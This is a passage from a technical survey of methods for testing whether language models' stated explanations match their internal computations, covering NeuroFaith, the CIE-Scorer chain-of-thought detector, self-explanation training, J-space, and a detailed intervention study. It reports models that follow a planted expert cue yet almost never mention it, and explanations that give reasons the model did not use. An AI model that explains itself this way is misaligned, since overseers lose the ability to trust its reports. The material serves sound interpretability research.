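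Tracing the answer also doesn't explain why Claude described the schoolbook method. The description is a post hoc explanation, and Claude may have learned how people explain addition from its training text. One would have to trace the explanation as well to find out.

### Looking for the intermediate step

The same study has stronger evidence about another kind of stated reason. Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the graph contains features for Texas between the prompt and the answer. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced these with California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the output changed to "Sacramento", so the model does use the state. They also found a shortcut that runs alongside the two-step path through the state, so the stated reason "I worked out that Dallas is in Texas" would be true but incomplete.

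Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroFaith*, score explanations of such two-step answers in bulk. For example, a model has to name the home country of the director of the film *Persona*. The director is Ingmar Bergman, so the answer is Sweden. The model answers first and then explains itself, and the scoring has three steps:

1. Another language model reads the explanation and extracts the intermediate step it names, such as "Ingmar Bergman".
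2. The researchers take the activations at the last token of "Persona" from seven layers in the early to middle part of the model. They insert each one into a new prompt that asks "What is the following?" and let the model describe it.
3. If any of these descriptions contains the name from the explanation, the explanation counts as faithful.

They tested each model on 1,500 questions that it had answered correctly and 1,500 that it had answered wrongly. The results for the correct answers of three Gemma 2 models were:

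| Model size (parameters) | Explanation names the right intermediate step | Right step found in the activations | Explanation scored as faithful | Right step named but not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 58.0% | 48.3% | 48.4% | 17.7% |
| 9 billion | 74.0% | 58.5% | 60.8% | 20.0% |
| 27 billion | 77.8% | 64.9% | 68.8% | 15.3% |

Bhan and colleagues call the cases in the last column "explainer parrots" because they think the model gives the expected explanation without having done the reasoning. One model correctly answered "Germany" and named the director Wim Wenders in its explanation, but his name didn't appear in any description of the activations. The model may have gone straight from the film to the country. It may instead have represented Wenders at a later word, or in a form that the method failed to decode, in which case a faithful explanation scored zero.

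Results on Socrates, a harder set of questions, suggest that checking activations probably misses some intermediate steps that are present in the model. Socrates is meant to exclude questions that a model can answer by a shortcut. The largest Gemma model answered 3.4% of the questions correctly. The right intermediate step was detected in its activations for 36.4% of these correct answers, while its explanations named that step for 72.8%. If the questions do prevent shortcuts, most of the undetected steps must have been somewhere in the model, except where it guessed the answer.

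The opposite error is also possible. A model may represent Bergman whenever it reads "Persona" and still reach the answer "Sweden" by the shortcut. Decoding shows only that the name is represented, so testing whether the answer depends on it requires an intervention like the swap of Texas for California.

Even moderate error rates can make individual verdicts unreliable. Suppose 80 out of 100 explanations are faithful, and the method finds the intermediate step for 80% of these and for 10% of the rest. It scores 66 explanations as faithful, 64 of them correctly, and rejects the other 34. Of those 34, 16 are faithful, so almost half of the rejections are wrong. These error rates are hypothetical, and the real ones are unknown because nobody has an independent record of how the models reached their answers.

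Bhan and colleagues used earlier work on two-step questions to choose where in the model to search. The scores differed by only about 10% between searching a single location and searching the full set. They didn't test a rival circuit, such as one in which the model works out the intermediate step at a later word.

The scores were also checked against the models' behaviour. If a faithful explanation names the wrong director, the model probably failed at the first step, so telling it the right director should help more than when the explanation already names the right one. This difference should be larger for explanations that score as faithful. Three tests of this kind on the Gemma models gave nine results, and eight went in the predicted direction. The scores therefore seem to track something real on average, but they could still be wrong about many individual explanations.

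### Naming a cause and leaving one out

A second version of NeuroFaith does intervene. The models sort news articles by topic or contract clauses by type, and then explain their choice. For each concept in an explanation, such as "financial markets", the researchers compute a direction by subtracting the average activation for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it. They remove this direction in ten steps and fit a straight line to the model's confidence in its answer. The slope of that line is the importance of the concept, and they set it to zero if it isn't statistically significant. (The formula as printed counts concepts whose removal raises the confidence, which is presumably a slip in the sign.)

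The score is the share of the named concepts that matter:

$$F = \frac{\text{named concepts with an effect on the answer}}{\text{all named concepts}}$$

The average for correct answers ranged from 53.0% to 96.0% across four models and two datasets. The researchers scored only concepts from a fixed list that a simple probe could detect in the activations, so the method does not cover reasons outside the list.

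The formula also doesn't penalize an explanation for leaving out a cause. In the example of the expert's verdict, suppose the explanation names two ideas from the subject matter, and both slightly affect the answer. It scores 100%, even if the answer would have been different without the expert. An explanation can therefore have a high score that supports each of its claims and still be badly misleading as a whole.

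Errors carry over when researchers use the scores as training labels. Bhan and colleagues found a direction in the activations that separates explanations scored as faithful from the others. Pushing the activations along it made 8.7–11.1% of the unfaithful two-step explanations score as faithful. One explanation had named Morris Halle as Carol Chomsky's husband, and after the push it correctly named Noam Chomsky, whose name the method had found in the activations. But the researchers used the same scoring method to judge whether the push had worked. An explanation that names the step the method happened to detect counts as an improvement, even if the answer came from somewhere else.

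### Comparing circuits with a chain of thought

NeuroFaith requires explanations that name definite concepts. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents CIE-Scorer, a detector for whole chains of thought, which may run to many sentences. Tracing every word would take too much memory, so CIE-Scorer selects a few words per sentence. It favours words the model was uncertain about and words whose replacement changes the rest of the sentence and what the model predicts next.

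For each sentence, the detector traces a circuit back from the last of these words, using transcoders. A small neural network then compresses the circuit into a list of numbers. A second list represents the text itself, and comes from the model's average activation in layer 15 over the sentence. The detector arranges each set of lists as a graph with one node per sentence, linking sentences that follow each other or have similar content. The distance between the two graphs is

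$$s = \min_{\pi}\sum_{i,j,k,l}\Big[\alpha\,\big(A_1(i,j)-A_2(k,l)\big)^2 + (1-\alpha)\,\lVert X_1(i)-X_2(k)\rVert^2\Big]\pi_{ik}\,\pi_{jl}$$

*X* stands for the lists of numbers and *A* for the strength of the links. The labels 1 and 2 identify the two graphs. The table *π* gives how much each sentence in one graph corresponds to each sentence in the other, and the formula uses the best match. The weight *α* sets how much differences in links count compared with differences in content. If *s* is above a threshold, the detector classifies the chain of thought as unfaithful.

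On texts written by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the detector's verdicts agreed with human labels 69% of the time for logic questions and 77–78% for questions about common misconceptions, algebra and biology. A language model that judged the text alone agreed with them 53–74% of the time. The detector's advantage on the logic questions was smaller when measured by F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms. The detector scored 60.8% and the judge 59.4%.

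Human labels, rather than the circuits, are the standard for faithfulness here. The annotators looked for visible signs that a text was justifying an answer already settled, or that its steps didn't connect with the question or the answer. Shen and colleagues trained the detector to give small distances to texts labelled faithful and large distances to the others. If the annotators labelled a plausible but false chain of thought as faithful, the detector is trained to give it a small distance too. Access to the circuits can't correct such a mistake, because the detector learns from the same labels which features of the circuits indicate faithfulness.

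The meaning of a small distance is also unclear, because both sides of the comparison come from the model's activations and neither is a translation of what the text claims. The traced circuit concerns how the model chose a word in the sentence, which may have little to do with how it reached the final answer.

Shen and colleagues changed how the detector selects words, which changes the circuits, though they didn't compare rival circuits that were equally good. On the logic questions, agreement with the labels fell from 69% to 58% when the selection used only the model's uncertainty, and to 61% when it used only the effects of replacing words. Some verdicts therefore depend on which circuit the detector traces, and the preferred circuit is just the one that best matches the annotators' labels.

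A detector trained on one dataset sometimes worked well on another. The one trained on common misconceptions reached about 90% of the usual F1 score on the logic questions. But most transfers to or from algebra gave less than half the usual score, which is hard to explain if the detectors measure in general whether a text matches the computation behind it.

### Training a model on interpretability results

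One can train a model to give better explanations instead of scoring them afterward. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) do this in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, using interpretability results as the correct answers. They keep the original model fixed and train a copy of it, or a different model, to answer questions about it, so the model that explains is no longer quite the model it describes.

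The training covers three kinds of question, and their answers differ in how much interpretation they contain:

| Question about the original model | Where the correct answer comes from | Result when a copy explains the original |
|---|---|---|
| What does this feature respond to? | A label that a language model wrote after seeing texts that activate the feature | 76.2 out of 100 for similarity to the label |
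| How does the output change if we replace these activations? | The result of the intervention | 64.0% of answers exactly right |
| How does the output change if we remove this hint? | The result of running the model without the hint | 83.4% of answers exactly right |

The first row is for Llama-3.1-8B and the other two are for Qwen3-8B.

The hint experiment is closest to the problem of stated reasons. The researchers added a line such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions and arranged for the hint to change about half of the answers. Before training, Qwen3-8B predicted a change 8.6% of the time, and its predictions were fully correct in 8.9% of cases. Training a copy of the model raised the fully correct share to 83.4%, compared with 58.1% for a Llama model trained to predict Qwen's behaviour.

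This standard works even when several mechanistic explanations fit the network, because every acceptable explanation must agree on whether the model's answer changes without the hint. But the test shows only whether the hint changed the answer, so a model that learns to say "without the hint I would have chosen B" hasn't learned to describe the steps by which the hint affected its choice.

The results of replacing activations are also facts. For the prompt "Paris is the capital of", the researchers inserted activations from "Rome is the capital of" and recorded whether the output changed to "Italy". That result holds under any account of the mechanism. The claim that it shows where the model normally stores the country is disputable, because the intervention may have worked through a dormant pathway.

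Feature descriptions are the weakest of the three standards. Researchers could choose other features to describe the same activations, and the label on any given feature may be wrong. Li and colleagues examined 100 descriptions that had received the lowest possible score. They traced 43.5% of these to poor labels and 11% to mistakes by the language model that scored them. For example, one feature responds to phrases such as "rather than" but is labeled as responding to technical terms about computation, so the trained model got no credit for correctly describing it as marking contrasts.

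This example also shows that a model doesn't always learn the errors in its training data. If the mistakes vary from label to label, training on thousands of labels can average them out. In a test of how well descriptions predict where a feature is active, the trained model's descriptions scored slightly higher than the labels it was trained on (45.1 against 43.3).

Consistent errors are more dangerous because a model can learn them as easily as the truth. Alice and Bob, for example, interpret the same XOR network differently. Training on Bob's labels would teach a model to say "I checked whether both inputs were on", and training on Alice's would teach it to say "I checked whether exactly one was on, case by case". Each model could score 100% on new questions, because the person who labeled its training data also supplies the test answers. If both readings fit the network, the score only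 shows which one the model has learned to repeat.

A model's apparent ability to introspect also doesn't settle which interpretation of its internals is right. Li and colleagues found that models generally explain themselves better than unrelated models do, which they attribute to privileged access to their own internals. For feature descriptions, though, two close relatives of Llama-3.1-8B scored as well as its own copy, with 77.0 and 77.1. In a repeat with Gemma-2-9B, an instruction-tuned version scored 57.1, while the model's own copy scored 43.5. Similar activations seem to help a model learn the feature labels, but they would help just as much if the labels were consistent but wrong.

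### What a model is ready to say

All these methods start from an account of how the model reached its answer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, July 2026) starts instead from what a model can report. It calls the relevant representations the *J-space*, after the *Jacobian lens* used to find them. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the lens measures the average effect of activations, across many contexts, on what the model goes on to write.

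The name "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory that the brain makes a small part of its processing available for report and deliberate reasoning while the rest stays automatic. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, place the J-space in a band of intermediate layers. Their commentary isn't fully independent, because they exchanged several rounds of questions with one of the researchers while the work was still changing.

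The J-space does more than prepare words for output. In Anthropic's example, once the concept "France" is active there, Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. Patterns in the J-space causally affect Claude's performance on such tasks. When the researchers prevented Claude from using the J-space, it still conversed normally but lost what Anthropic calls its higher-order cognitive functions.

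This could help determine whether a model omitted a cause it could have reported, which tracing leaves open. If the paths that compute 36 + 59 lie outside the J-space, Claude may have had no way of describing them, and its schoolbook explanation would be a reconstruction. If the estimate and the last digit are both in the J-space, Claude had the material for a better explanation and didn't use it.

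The J-space is a less direct standard for whether the explanation is true. Anthropic says the J-space isn't involved in most of what the model does, including using correct grammar and recalling simple facts. Suppose a model writes "are" and explains that the subject is plural. That reason may be faithful even if "plural" never entered the J-space, but a score based on the J-space would mark it wrong.

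A false reason could also pass the check. When Claude describes the schoolbook method, it is ready to write "carry", so the concept may well be in the J-space. Finding it there would only show that Claude is about to write the word. The check has to examine the J-space while Claude is computing the answer, and even then the concept might be present without affecting the result.

The lens also averages over many contexts, so, like circuit error and IIA, it can mislead about a single answer. If "expert" were active in the J-space while the model wrote an explanation that didn't mention the expert, it would be more plausible that the model had used the cue. Establishing this would still require changing the representation of the expert and checking whether the explanation changes too.

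## A controlled test of whether an explanation uses the cause of the answer

In the expert case, Eftekharizadeh changed the model's internal representation of the expert's verdict and measured whether the explanation changed too. This tests whether the model used the verdict while writing the explanation. If the expert changed the answer, an explanation that leaves the expert out is unfaithful either way.

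### The cue and its paired version

The questions are 2,116 multiple-choice items from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, and each has at least two wrong options. The expert's sentence, or cue, names one wrong option, X. Without the cue, the three main models chose X about 22% of the time. The study later added a fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B.

| Model | Increase in answers of X | Explanations that mention the cue |
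|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 percentage points | 1.75% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.8 percentage points | 0.43% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 percentage points | 6.43% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 29.7 percentage points | 1.37% |

Eftekharizadeh used a keyword search to find the mentions, then checked the hits by hand and looked for any that the search had missed. It had missed only eight in 8,464 explanations. Seven of those eight explanations broke off just before the word for the expert, because every explanation stopped after 48 tokens (words or parts of words). Longer explanations might mention the expert more often. Qwen3-8B mentioned the cue in 16.70% of explanations when it had resisted the cue, but in only 3.12% when it had followed it, so many of its mentions probably express disagreement with the expert rather than admit influence.

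For the internal tests, the prompt contains the question with its cue, an answer line naming X, and the words "Why did you choose (X)? Because". The answer is always X, even if the model originally chose another option, so an intervention can change the explanation but not the answer. Each question also has a paired version in which the expert names a different wrong option, X′. If the explanation uses the verdict, giving the model the internal state that belongs to X′ should make its explanation more like the one it would give if the expert had named X′.

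The main measurement uses the model's probabilities for the first word of the explanation:

$$\Delta = \frac{\langle p^* - p,\; u\rangle}{\langle p' - p,\; u\rangle}, \qquad u = \log p' - \log p$$

Here *p* holds the probabilities when the expert names X, *p′* those when the expert names X′, and *p\** those after the intervention. The angle brackets denote the sum of the products of matching entries. Suppose only two first words are possible, and changing the expert's verdict in the prompt raises the chance of one of them from 50% to 60%. An intervention that raises it to 55% has a Δ of 0.5, because it produces half the change.

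Changing the verdict in the prompt does affect the first word. Eftekharizadeh puts the difference at 0.074 nats of KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. With two possible words, that is roughly a change from 50% to 68 or 69%. So the explanation depends to some extent on the cue's text. But the expert's sentence is still in the prompt, and the model may be reacting to an expert who now contradicts the answer. The internal tests check more specifically whether the explanation uses what the cue left in the model's internal state when the model was choosing its answer.

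### When a few components carry the effect

In Qwen3-1.7B, the 24 components that mattered most to the explanation recovered 2.42 times as much of the cue's effect as random components did. This suggests a circuit for the expert's verdict, but the same components might matter for writing any fluent text.

A *specificity control* addresses this sort of alternative by applying the same procedure with an intervention that carries no information about the variable under test. Here the control was a random set of components of the same types from the same layers. On a separate group of questions, the top components recovered 1.85 times as much as the control, and the effect was 0.57 times its spread. Eftekharizadeh had required at least 2 on both measures.

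The method can find a strong effect. In earlier work with a different cue, 24 of the same model's 476 components recovered 91% of the cue's effect on the *answer*, 2.85 times as much as a matched random set. But even that result depended on the scoring. When Eftekharizadeh scored the whole sequence instead of one position, the ratio fell to 1.28, and a single random component reproduced 104% of the effect.

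The failed check on the explanation mainly shows that the signal was too weak to assign to particular components. A pass would not have been conclusive either, because the random sets matched the top components in layer and type but not in their general importance for writing.

### When transplanted activations move the explanation

To test the connection between answer and explanation more directly, Eftekharizadeh copied activations from the run in which Qwen3-1.7B chose its answer into the run that produced the explanation. On 40 questions set aside for developing the method, this gave a Δ of 0.194, about a fifth of the effect of changing the verdict in the prompt. On its own, this result suggests that the copied activations carried the verdict into the explanation.

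The specificity control was a transplant from a run in which the expert had named X′. It gave a Δ of 0.189. If the transplant had carried the verdict, two opposite verdicts should have had different effects. The results can be split into a part that both transplants share and a part that depends on the verdict:

$$G = \frac{\Delta_X + \Delta_{X'}}{2}, \qquad C = \frac{\Delta_{X'} - \Delta_X}{2}$$

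With these numbers, the general part *G* is 0.1915 and the verdict-specific part *C* is −0.0025, so nearly the whole effect is general. Eftekharizadeh traced the effect to a misalignment in the procedure, which had matched tokens by their position in the prompt and so pasted activations for the words of the cue onto words of the question.

A corrected version used a neutral sentence of the same length, in which the expert "did not conclude what the answer is". *G* was then −0.0051 and *C* was −0.0009, and both 95% intervals included zero. The paper's main text calls the general part "clearly nonzero", but the interval for that part, from −0.050 to 0.035, doesn't support this.

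A sham test, in which the expert recommended an option (Z) that did not exist, showed a clear general effect. *G* was −0.0534, about ten times as large as with the neutral sentence, while *C* was still close to zero. A transplant can therefore affect an explanation without conveying which option the expert named. The corrected test does not rule out a verdict-specific effect of up to about 2% of the full change. Eftekharizadeh abandoned the method at this stage and never ran it on the final test questions.

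### When the cue is readable from the activations

Activations can contain information that the network doesn't use. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes reliably recovered linguistic properties from models that could not use those properties for their task. To test whether a model uses a property, *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removed it from the activations and measured how much the model's behaviour changed. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) found that probes could read many task variables in models that solve Sudoku puzzles and mazes, but removing the directions the probes used had about as much effect as removing random directions.

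Eftekharizadeh's main experiment also combines reading with removal. It examines the last token of the question prompt, where the model is about to give its answer, and treats the activations there as a sum:

$$h_{ic} = \alpha_i + \beta_c + \varepsilon_{ic}$$

α depends on the question *i*, β depends on the option *c* that the expert named, and ε is the remainder. Subtracting the activations for X from those for X′ on the same question cancels α and leaves β_X′ − β_X plus noise. Eftekharizadeh estimated the β terms on four-fifths of the questions, used them to predict these differences on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until every question had been held out.

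The predictions were very accurate, with an R² (1 is perfect prediction) between 0.938 and 0.972 in the three main models. R² was also 0.941 in Llama-3.2-1B, even though the cue had less than half as much effect on that model's answers. How easily the cue can be read is therefore a poor indicator of how much it influences the model.

Two interventions then tested whether the explanation uses this information. Both act along a direction *v*, which is the difference β_X′ − β_X scaled to length 1. *Erasing* removes the part of the activations that lies along *v*. *Replacing* sets that part to the value it has when the expert names X′, so it is an interchange intervention along a single direction.

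Each intervention had two controls: a random direction with the same statistical profile as the model's activations, and a *scrambled-label direction*. To make the second, Eftekharizadeh randomly reassigned the option letters for each training question, so that a change from A to C might count as a change from D to B, and then fitted the direction by the same procedure. Hewitt and Liang introduced the idea in 2019, when they trained probes on shuffled labels. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) explains that such a probe can succeed only by memorising, so the gap between its accuracy and the real probe's shows how much the real probe extracted.

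### The decision rule and the results

Under Eftekharizadeh's rule, a result had to meet three conditions:

- The 95% interval for the cue direction's effect excludes zero.
- The control's effect is less than half the size of the cue direction's effect, even at the upper end of the 95% interval for the ratio.
- The control's effect lies within 0.10 of zero on the Δ scale.

Each control ran with three random seeds, giving 12 comparisons per model. The last condition made no difference because 0.10 is about 35 times the cue direction's largest effect in any model.

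| Model | R² | Δ after erasing | Δ after replacing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.938 | 0.0000 | −0.0002 | No detectable effect |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.972 | −0.000009 | 0.000116 | Replacing has a detectable but tiny effect; fails |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.955 | 0.0028 | 0.0000 | Erasing has a clear effect; fails against scrambled labels |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.941 | −0.0006 | 0.00047 | Replacing passes |

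The Llama-3.2-3B results show why the choice of control matters. Erasing the cue direction gave a Δ of 0.0028, while erasing random directions gave between −0.0010 and −0.0003, a statistically clear difference with every seed. A researcher using only random directions as a control could have reported that the explanation depends on the expert's verdict. But erasing the scrambled-label directions gave 0.0017 to 0.0022, or 61–76% of the cue direction's effect. The cue direction's effect was still reliably larger for two of the three seeds, so part of it may be specific to the verdict, though not enough to meet the rule.

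The largest of these effects is only 0.28% of the effect of changing the verdict in the prompt. The intervention alters one direction at one token in an early layer and leaves the expert's sentence unchanged, so the model could still read the verdict from that sentence while writing its explanation. The experiment therefore had little chance of detecting whether the model did this.

Eftekharizadeh's test may also have targeted the wrong layer. It used the layer where the cue was easiest to read, which was the second or third, but that may not be the layer the model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports such mismatches in image models that count objects. Probes could read the count from last-layer activations that no longer affected the prediction. They found little information about the count in the middle layers, even though replacing certain activations there changed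 the prediction.

The interventions also rarely changed the written explanation. In one run on Llama-3.2-3B, 1,987 of 2,010 measurements of the change in the text were exactly zero. The model always writes its most probable next word, so a small shift in probability usually leaves the text the same.

### Do scrambled labels remove the cue?

The result for Llama-3.2-3B counts against the cue direction only if scrambling removes the cue's identity. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) found that a similar kind of scrambling often leaves much of the original direction intact. They studied a direction that makes Qwen3-14B less likely to agree with a user's mistakes, computed by averaging the differences in activations between pairs of opposed answers. They scrambled it by randomly reversing the sign of each difference before averaging.

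The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Of 320 scrambled directions, 25.3% had a cosine above 0.5 with the real one. The higher a scrambled direction's cosine with the real one, the larger its effect tended to be, with a rank correlation of 0.94. Only four scrambled directions had a larger effect than the real one, and all four had cosines above 0.80.

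For example, suppose three pairs of answers differ by (2, 0), (3, 0) and (4, 0). Their average difference is (3, 0). Reversing the second difference reduces the average to (1, 0), but scaling either average to length 1 gives (1, 0). The scrambling did not change the direction because all the differences lie along one line.

Eftekharizadeh's scrambled directions may have the same problem. Each is a weighted sum of the same activation differences that produced the real direction. An R² of about 0.95 means that these differences mostly reflect which options the expert named, so a scrambled direction probably still carries information about the verdict, mixed up between options. Reversing a direction doesn't help either, because erasing along *v* and along −*v* removes the same component. Eftekharizadeh reports no cosines between the scrambled and real directions, so their overlap is unknown.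 If it is large, a scrambled direction could reproduce most of the effect even though the explanation does use the verdict.

A direction can pass the control, at least when researchers add it to the activations instead of erasing it. A direction that makes a model continue English text in French passed all of Luo and colleagues' controls in two models, although these tests used a more balanced form of scrambling. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) tested directions for seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, in four models and found that they clearly outperformed directions fitted to shuffled labels.

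### Unequal edits and the one pass

Two interventions can change the activations by different amounts even when their directions have equal length. For an activation pattern of (3, 4), erasing along (1, 0) removes 3 units, erasing along (0, 1) removes 4, and erasing along (0.8, −0.6) removes nothing because the pattern has no component in that direction. Eftekharizadeh therefore measured the size of each edit.

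In Llama-3.2-3B, the typical edit along the scrambled directions was 0.83 to 1.04 times as large as the edit along the cue direction, so differences in edit size don't explain why the scrambled control did so well. Edits along the random directions were about 1.9 times as large as those along the cue direction.

The audit matters most for Llama-3.2-1B, the only model that met the decision rule. Replacing the cue direction gave a Δ of 0.00047, with a 95% interval from 0.00020 to 0.00075. The scrambled directions reproduced only 16–23% of this effect and the random directions 1–4%, so the result passed with all three seeds. But the edit along the cue direction was about three times as large as the scrambled edits and twelve times as large as the random ones.

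Some imbalance is expected because the cue direction is fitted to the difference between the activations for X and X′. Replacing moves the activations by the part of that difference that lies along the chosen direction, and other directions capture less of the difference. In every model, the controls for replacing made less than half as large a change as the cue direction did.

The scrambled edits were typically 0.355 to 0.385 times as large as the cue edit. If effects grow in proportion to edit size, equal edits would have raised the scrambled directions' share from 16–23% to roughly 42–65%, a range that includes the 50% limit. Effects may not scale this way, and Eftekharizadeh deliberately did not adjust for edit size after seeing the result. The result therefore still counts as a formal pass, but the cue edit's larger size might explain it.

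Researchers can avoid the problem by matching the edits in advance. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) accepted shuffled and random controls only if they were exactly the same size as the real edit. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026), which tests chains of thought by removing features from the activations, built each control by removing random features until the total removed was about as large as in the real edit. Edits of the same size can still disrupt a model by different amounts, because it is more sensitive to some directions than to others. Luo and colleagues instead adjusted the edits so that they all changed the model's output on unrelated prompts by the same amount.

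### What the comparison leaves open

The answer stays at X when the expert's verdict changes from X to X′, so the expert goes from agreeing with the answer to contradicting it. An effect on the explanation could come from the change in the option named or from the change in agreement. The model might represent only whether the expert agrees, and use that without using the option the expert named. Comparing two verdicts that both contradict the answer would hold agreement constant, but it would leave out the case of interest, in which the model has followed the expert.

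Eftekharizadeh also combines questions on which a model followed the cue with questions on which it resisted. When the model resisted, it has to explain an answer it never chose, so the explanation cannot draw on the cause of that choice. This applies to 1,005 of the 2,116 questions in the full set for Llama-3.2-1B, so its single pass is even weaker evidence that explanations draw on what produced the answer.

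The study is a single-author preprint, and the largest model it tests has 8 billion parameters. It uses an artificial cue in a fixed sentence, whereas a bias acquired in training might be spread more widely through the network. Its interventions cannot detect a non-linear encoding or an influence that requires coordinated changes at several tokens. Because of these gaps, a failed test supports only the verdict "not established".

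Training may also change how closely explanations are tied to answers. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained Qwen3-8B to say how its answer would change without a hint, while keeping its answers close to those it gave before training. They then copied activations between pairs of prompts. Where this changed the answer, it tended to change the explanation too, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.527 in a model trained without the constraint on its answers. This suggests that the computations behind the answer and the explanation overlap more after such training. But both prompts in a pair contained the same hint, so the result doesn't show that the explanation depends on what the hint said.

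### A rival hypothesis is not yet a rival circuit

The favourable results in Eftekharizadeh's study fit two accounts, one in which the explanation uses the verdict and one in which it does not. This resembles the choice between the two XOR algorithms, which IIA can't distinguish because both can score perfectly. In the expert case, however, the favourable results don't test the second account, because a high R² shows that the verdict is present in the activations, which both accounts allow. The study also doesn't list the possible circuits or find two that fit equally well.

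If a high R² is the only criterion, the identified set contains both mechanisms that use the verdict and mechanisms that ignore it, so whether the explanation used the verdict is undecided. A good specificity control adds a criterion that excludes the mechanisms in which the verdict makes no difference.

Passing such a control would not identify a unique circuit. The verdict might reach the explanation through the words of the cue, through the state left over from answering, or through both. In the experiment by Luo and colleagues, directions with a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to the original still had 73% of its effect, so a direction can do much better than random ones without being the only one that works. But in every mechanism still consistent with the results, the verdict would influence the explanation, so the test would confirm that influence even though the circuit remained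 unknown.

A failed control leaves mechanisms of both kinds in the set, so the claim stays undecided.

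## Criteria that reduce the number of acceptable explanations

When several explanations pass the same tests, researchers can add a criterion to rule some of them out. In Alice and Bob's XOR network, for example, Bob's reading of the three hidden neurons makes the stated reason "I checked whether both inputs were on" true, while Alice's reading makes "I checked whether exactly the first was on" true. Both readings have an IIA of 1. If these are the only candidates, a criterion that removes one of them leaves a single acceptable explanation.

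### Fewest parts

Many researchers prefer the smallest circuit that works, but "smallest" has several meanings. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) calls a circuit *locally minimal* if removing any single component breaks it. Such a circuit can still contain unnecessary components. For example, if one neuron adds 5 to the output and another subtracts 5, removing either one alone makes the output wrong, but removing both changes nothing. A circuit is *subset-minimal* if removing any group of its components breaks it. A *cardinally minimal* circuit has the fewest components of any working circuit in the network.

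Even cardinal minimality can leave more than one explanation. In the network that copies its input to A and B, for example, two one-neuron circuits are equally small. Méloux and colleagues report that neither simplicity nor sparsity could single out one explanation in their experiments. They also doubt that anyone should dismiss an entirely different explanation just because it has one more node.

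Preferring simple algorithms removes most, but not all, of the acceptable explanations for one of their networks. They listed 56 formulas that compute XOR with AND, OR and NOT. Four of these aligned perfectly with the network, through 12 alignment maps in total. Two of the four formulas have two intermediate variables and the others have four, so keeping only the simplest leaves four maps. The two remaining formulas are the same algorithm in different notation. Each checks whether both inputs are on and whether at least one is, and the maps differ only in which neuron they assign to the second check.

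This selection does not change the verdict on either stated reason. In all 12 maps, the same neuron records whether both inputs are on, and none of the four formulas checks for the first input alone. Within the limits of that search, the evidence had already confirmed one reason and refuted the other. The preference for simplicity removed two needlessly complicated formulas but did not determine the location.

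### Shortest description

Counting parts ignores how complicated each part is. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) points out that a network could in principle store a whole collection of texts as a string of bits in a single weight, which would make it very sparse but not at all simple. The *minimum description length* principle instead favours the hypothesis *H* that minimises |*H*| + |*D*:*H*|, where |*H*| is the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis and |*D*:*H*| is the number needed to describe the data once the hypothesis is known.

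Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, apply the principle to explanations of networks:

$$L(\text{network}) = L(\text{explanation}) + L(\text{network} \mid \text{explanation})$$

The last term measures how much information is needed to correct whatever the explanation gets wrong about the network's behaviour. Because researchers know the network exactly, Gauderis and colleagues set a limit on the error and look for the shortest explanation within it, rather than simply minimising the sum.

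A strict measure of description length would also count the alignment map. This matters for the theorem by Sutter, Minder and colleagues because its maps work like lookup tables. The table for XOR has only four rows, so it adds little length, but a language model's table would need a row for every possible text, and a false explanation that relied on it would be enormously long. Description length can therefore narrow down both the algorithm and its location, and it does so best when there are many inputs.

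It doesn't settle the dispute between Alice and Bob, because the length of an algorithm depends on the language in which one writes it. Suppose the cost is the number of gates, and one of the available gates is AND-NOT, which is on when its first input is on and its second is off:

| Available gates | Both-on algorithm (Bob) | One-alone algorithm (Alice) |
|---|---|---|
| AND, OR, NOT | 4 gates | 5 gates |
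| AND, OR, AND-NOT | 3 gates | 3 gates |
| OR, AND-NOT | 4 gates | 3 gates |

Bob's algorithm is shorter with the usual gates, but Alice's is shorter if AND has to be built from two AND-NOT gates. The choice of language matters here because a single gate determines which algorithm is shorter. It matters less when explanations differ greatly in length, since translating from one language to another adds a roughly fixed number of bits.

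Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge this dependence. They divide an explanation into a description of the network's parts and wiring, whose length a computer can measure, and a description of how those parts relate to human concepts, whose length varies from person to person. Rewriting a network more compactly improves the explanation only if it shortens the first description more than it lengthens the second. Replacing linear parts with non-linear ones could shorten the network's description but make it harder to understand.

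Researchers must also decide whether to describe a model's weights or the algorithm those weights carry out, which is what the stated reason is about. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits the weights into components and looks for a short description of the components that matter on each input. The paper calls this "merely a proxy measure" because a short list of weights may still carry out a complicated computation.

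### Do the omitted components matter?

A circuit that works alone may leave out components that the full network uses. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers should have to justify each omission causally. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) turns a demand of this kind into two scores:

$$\text{kept} = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{left} = \frac{m(\bar C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

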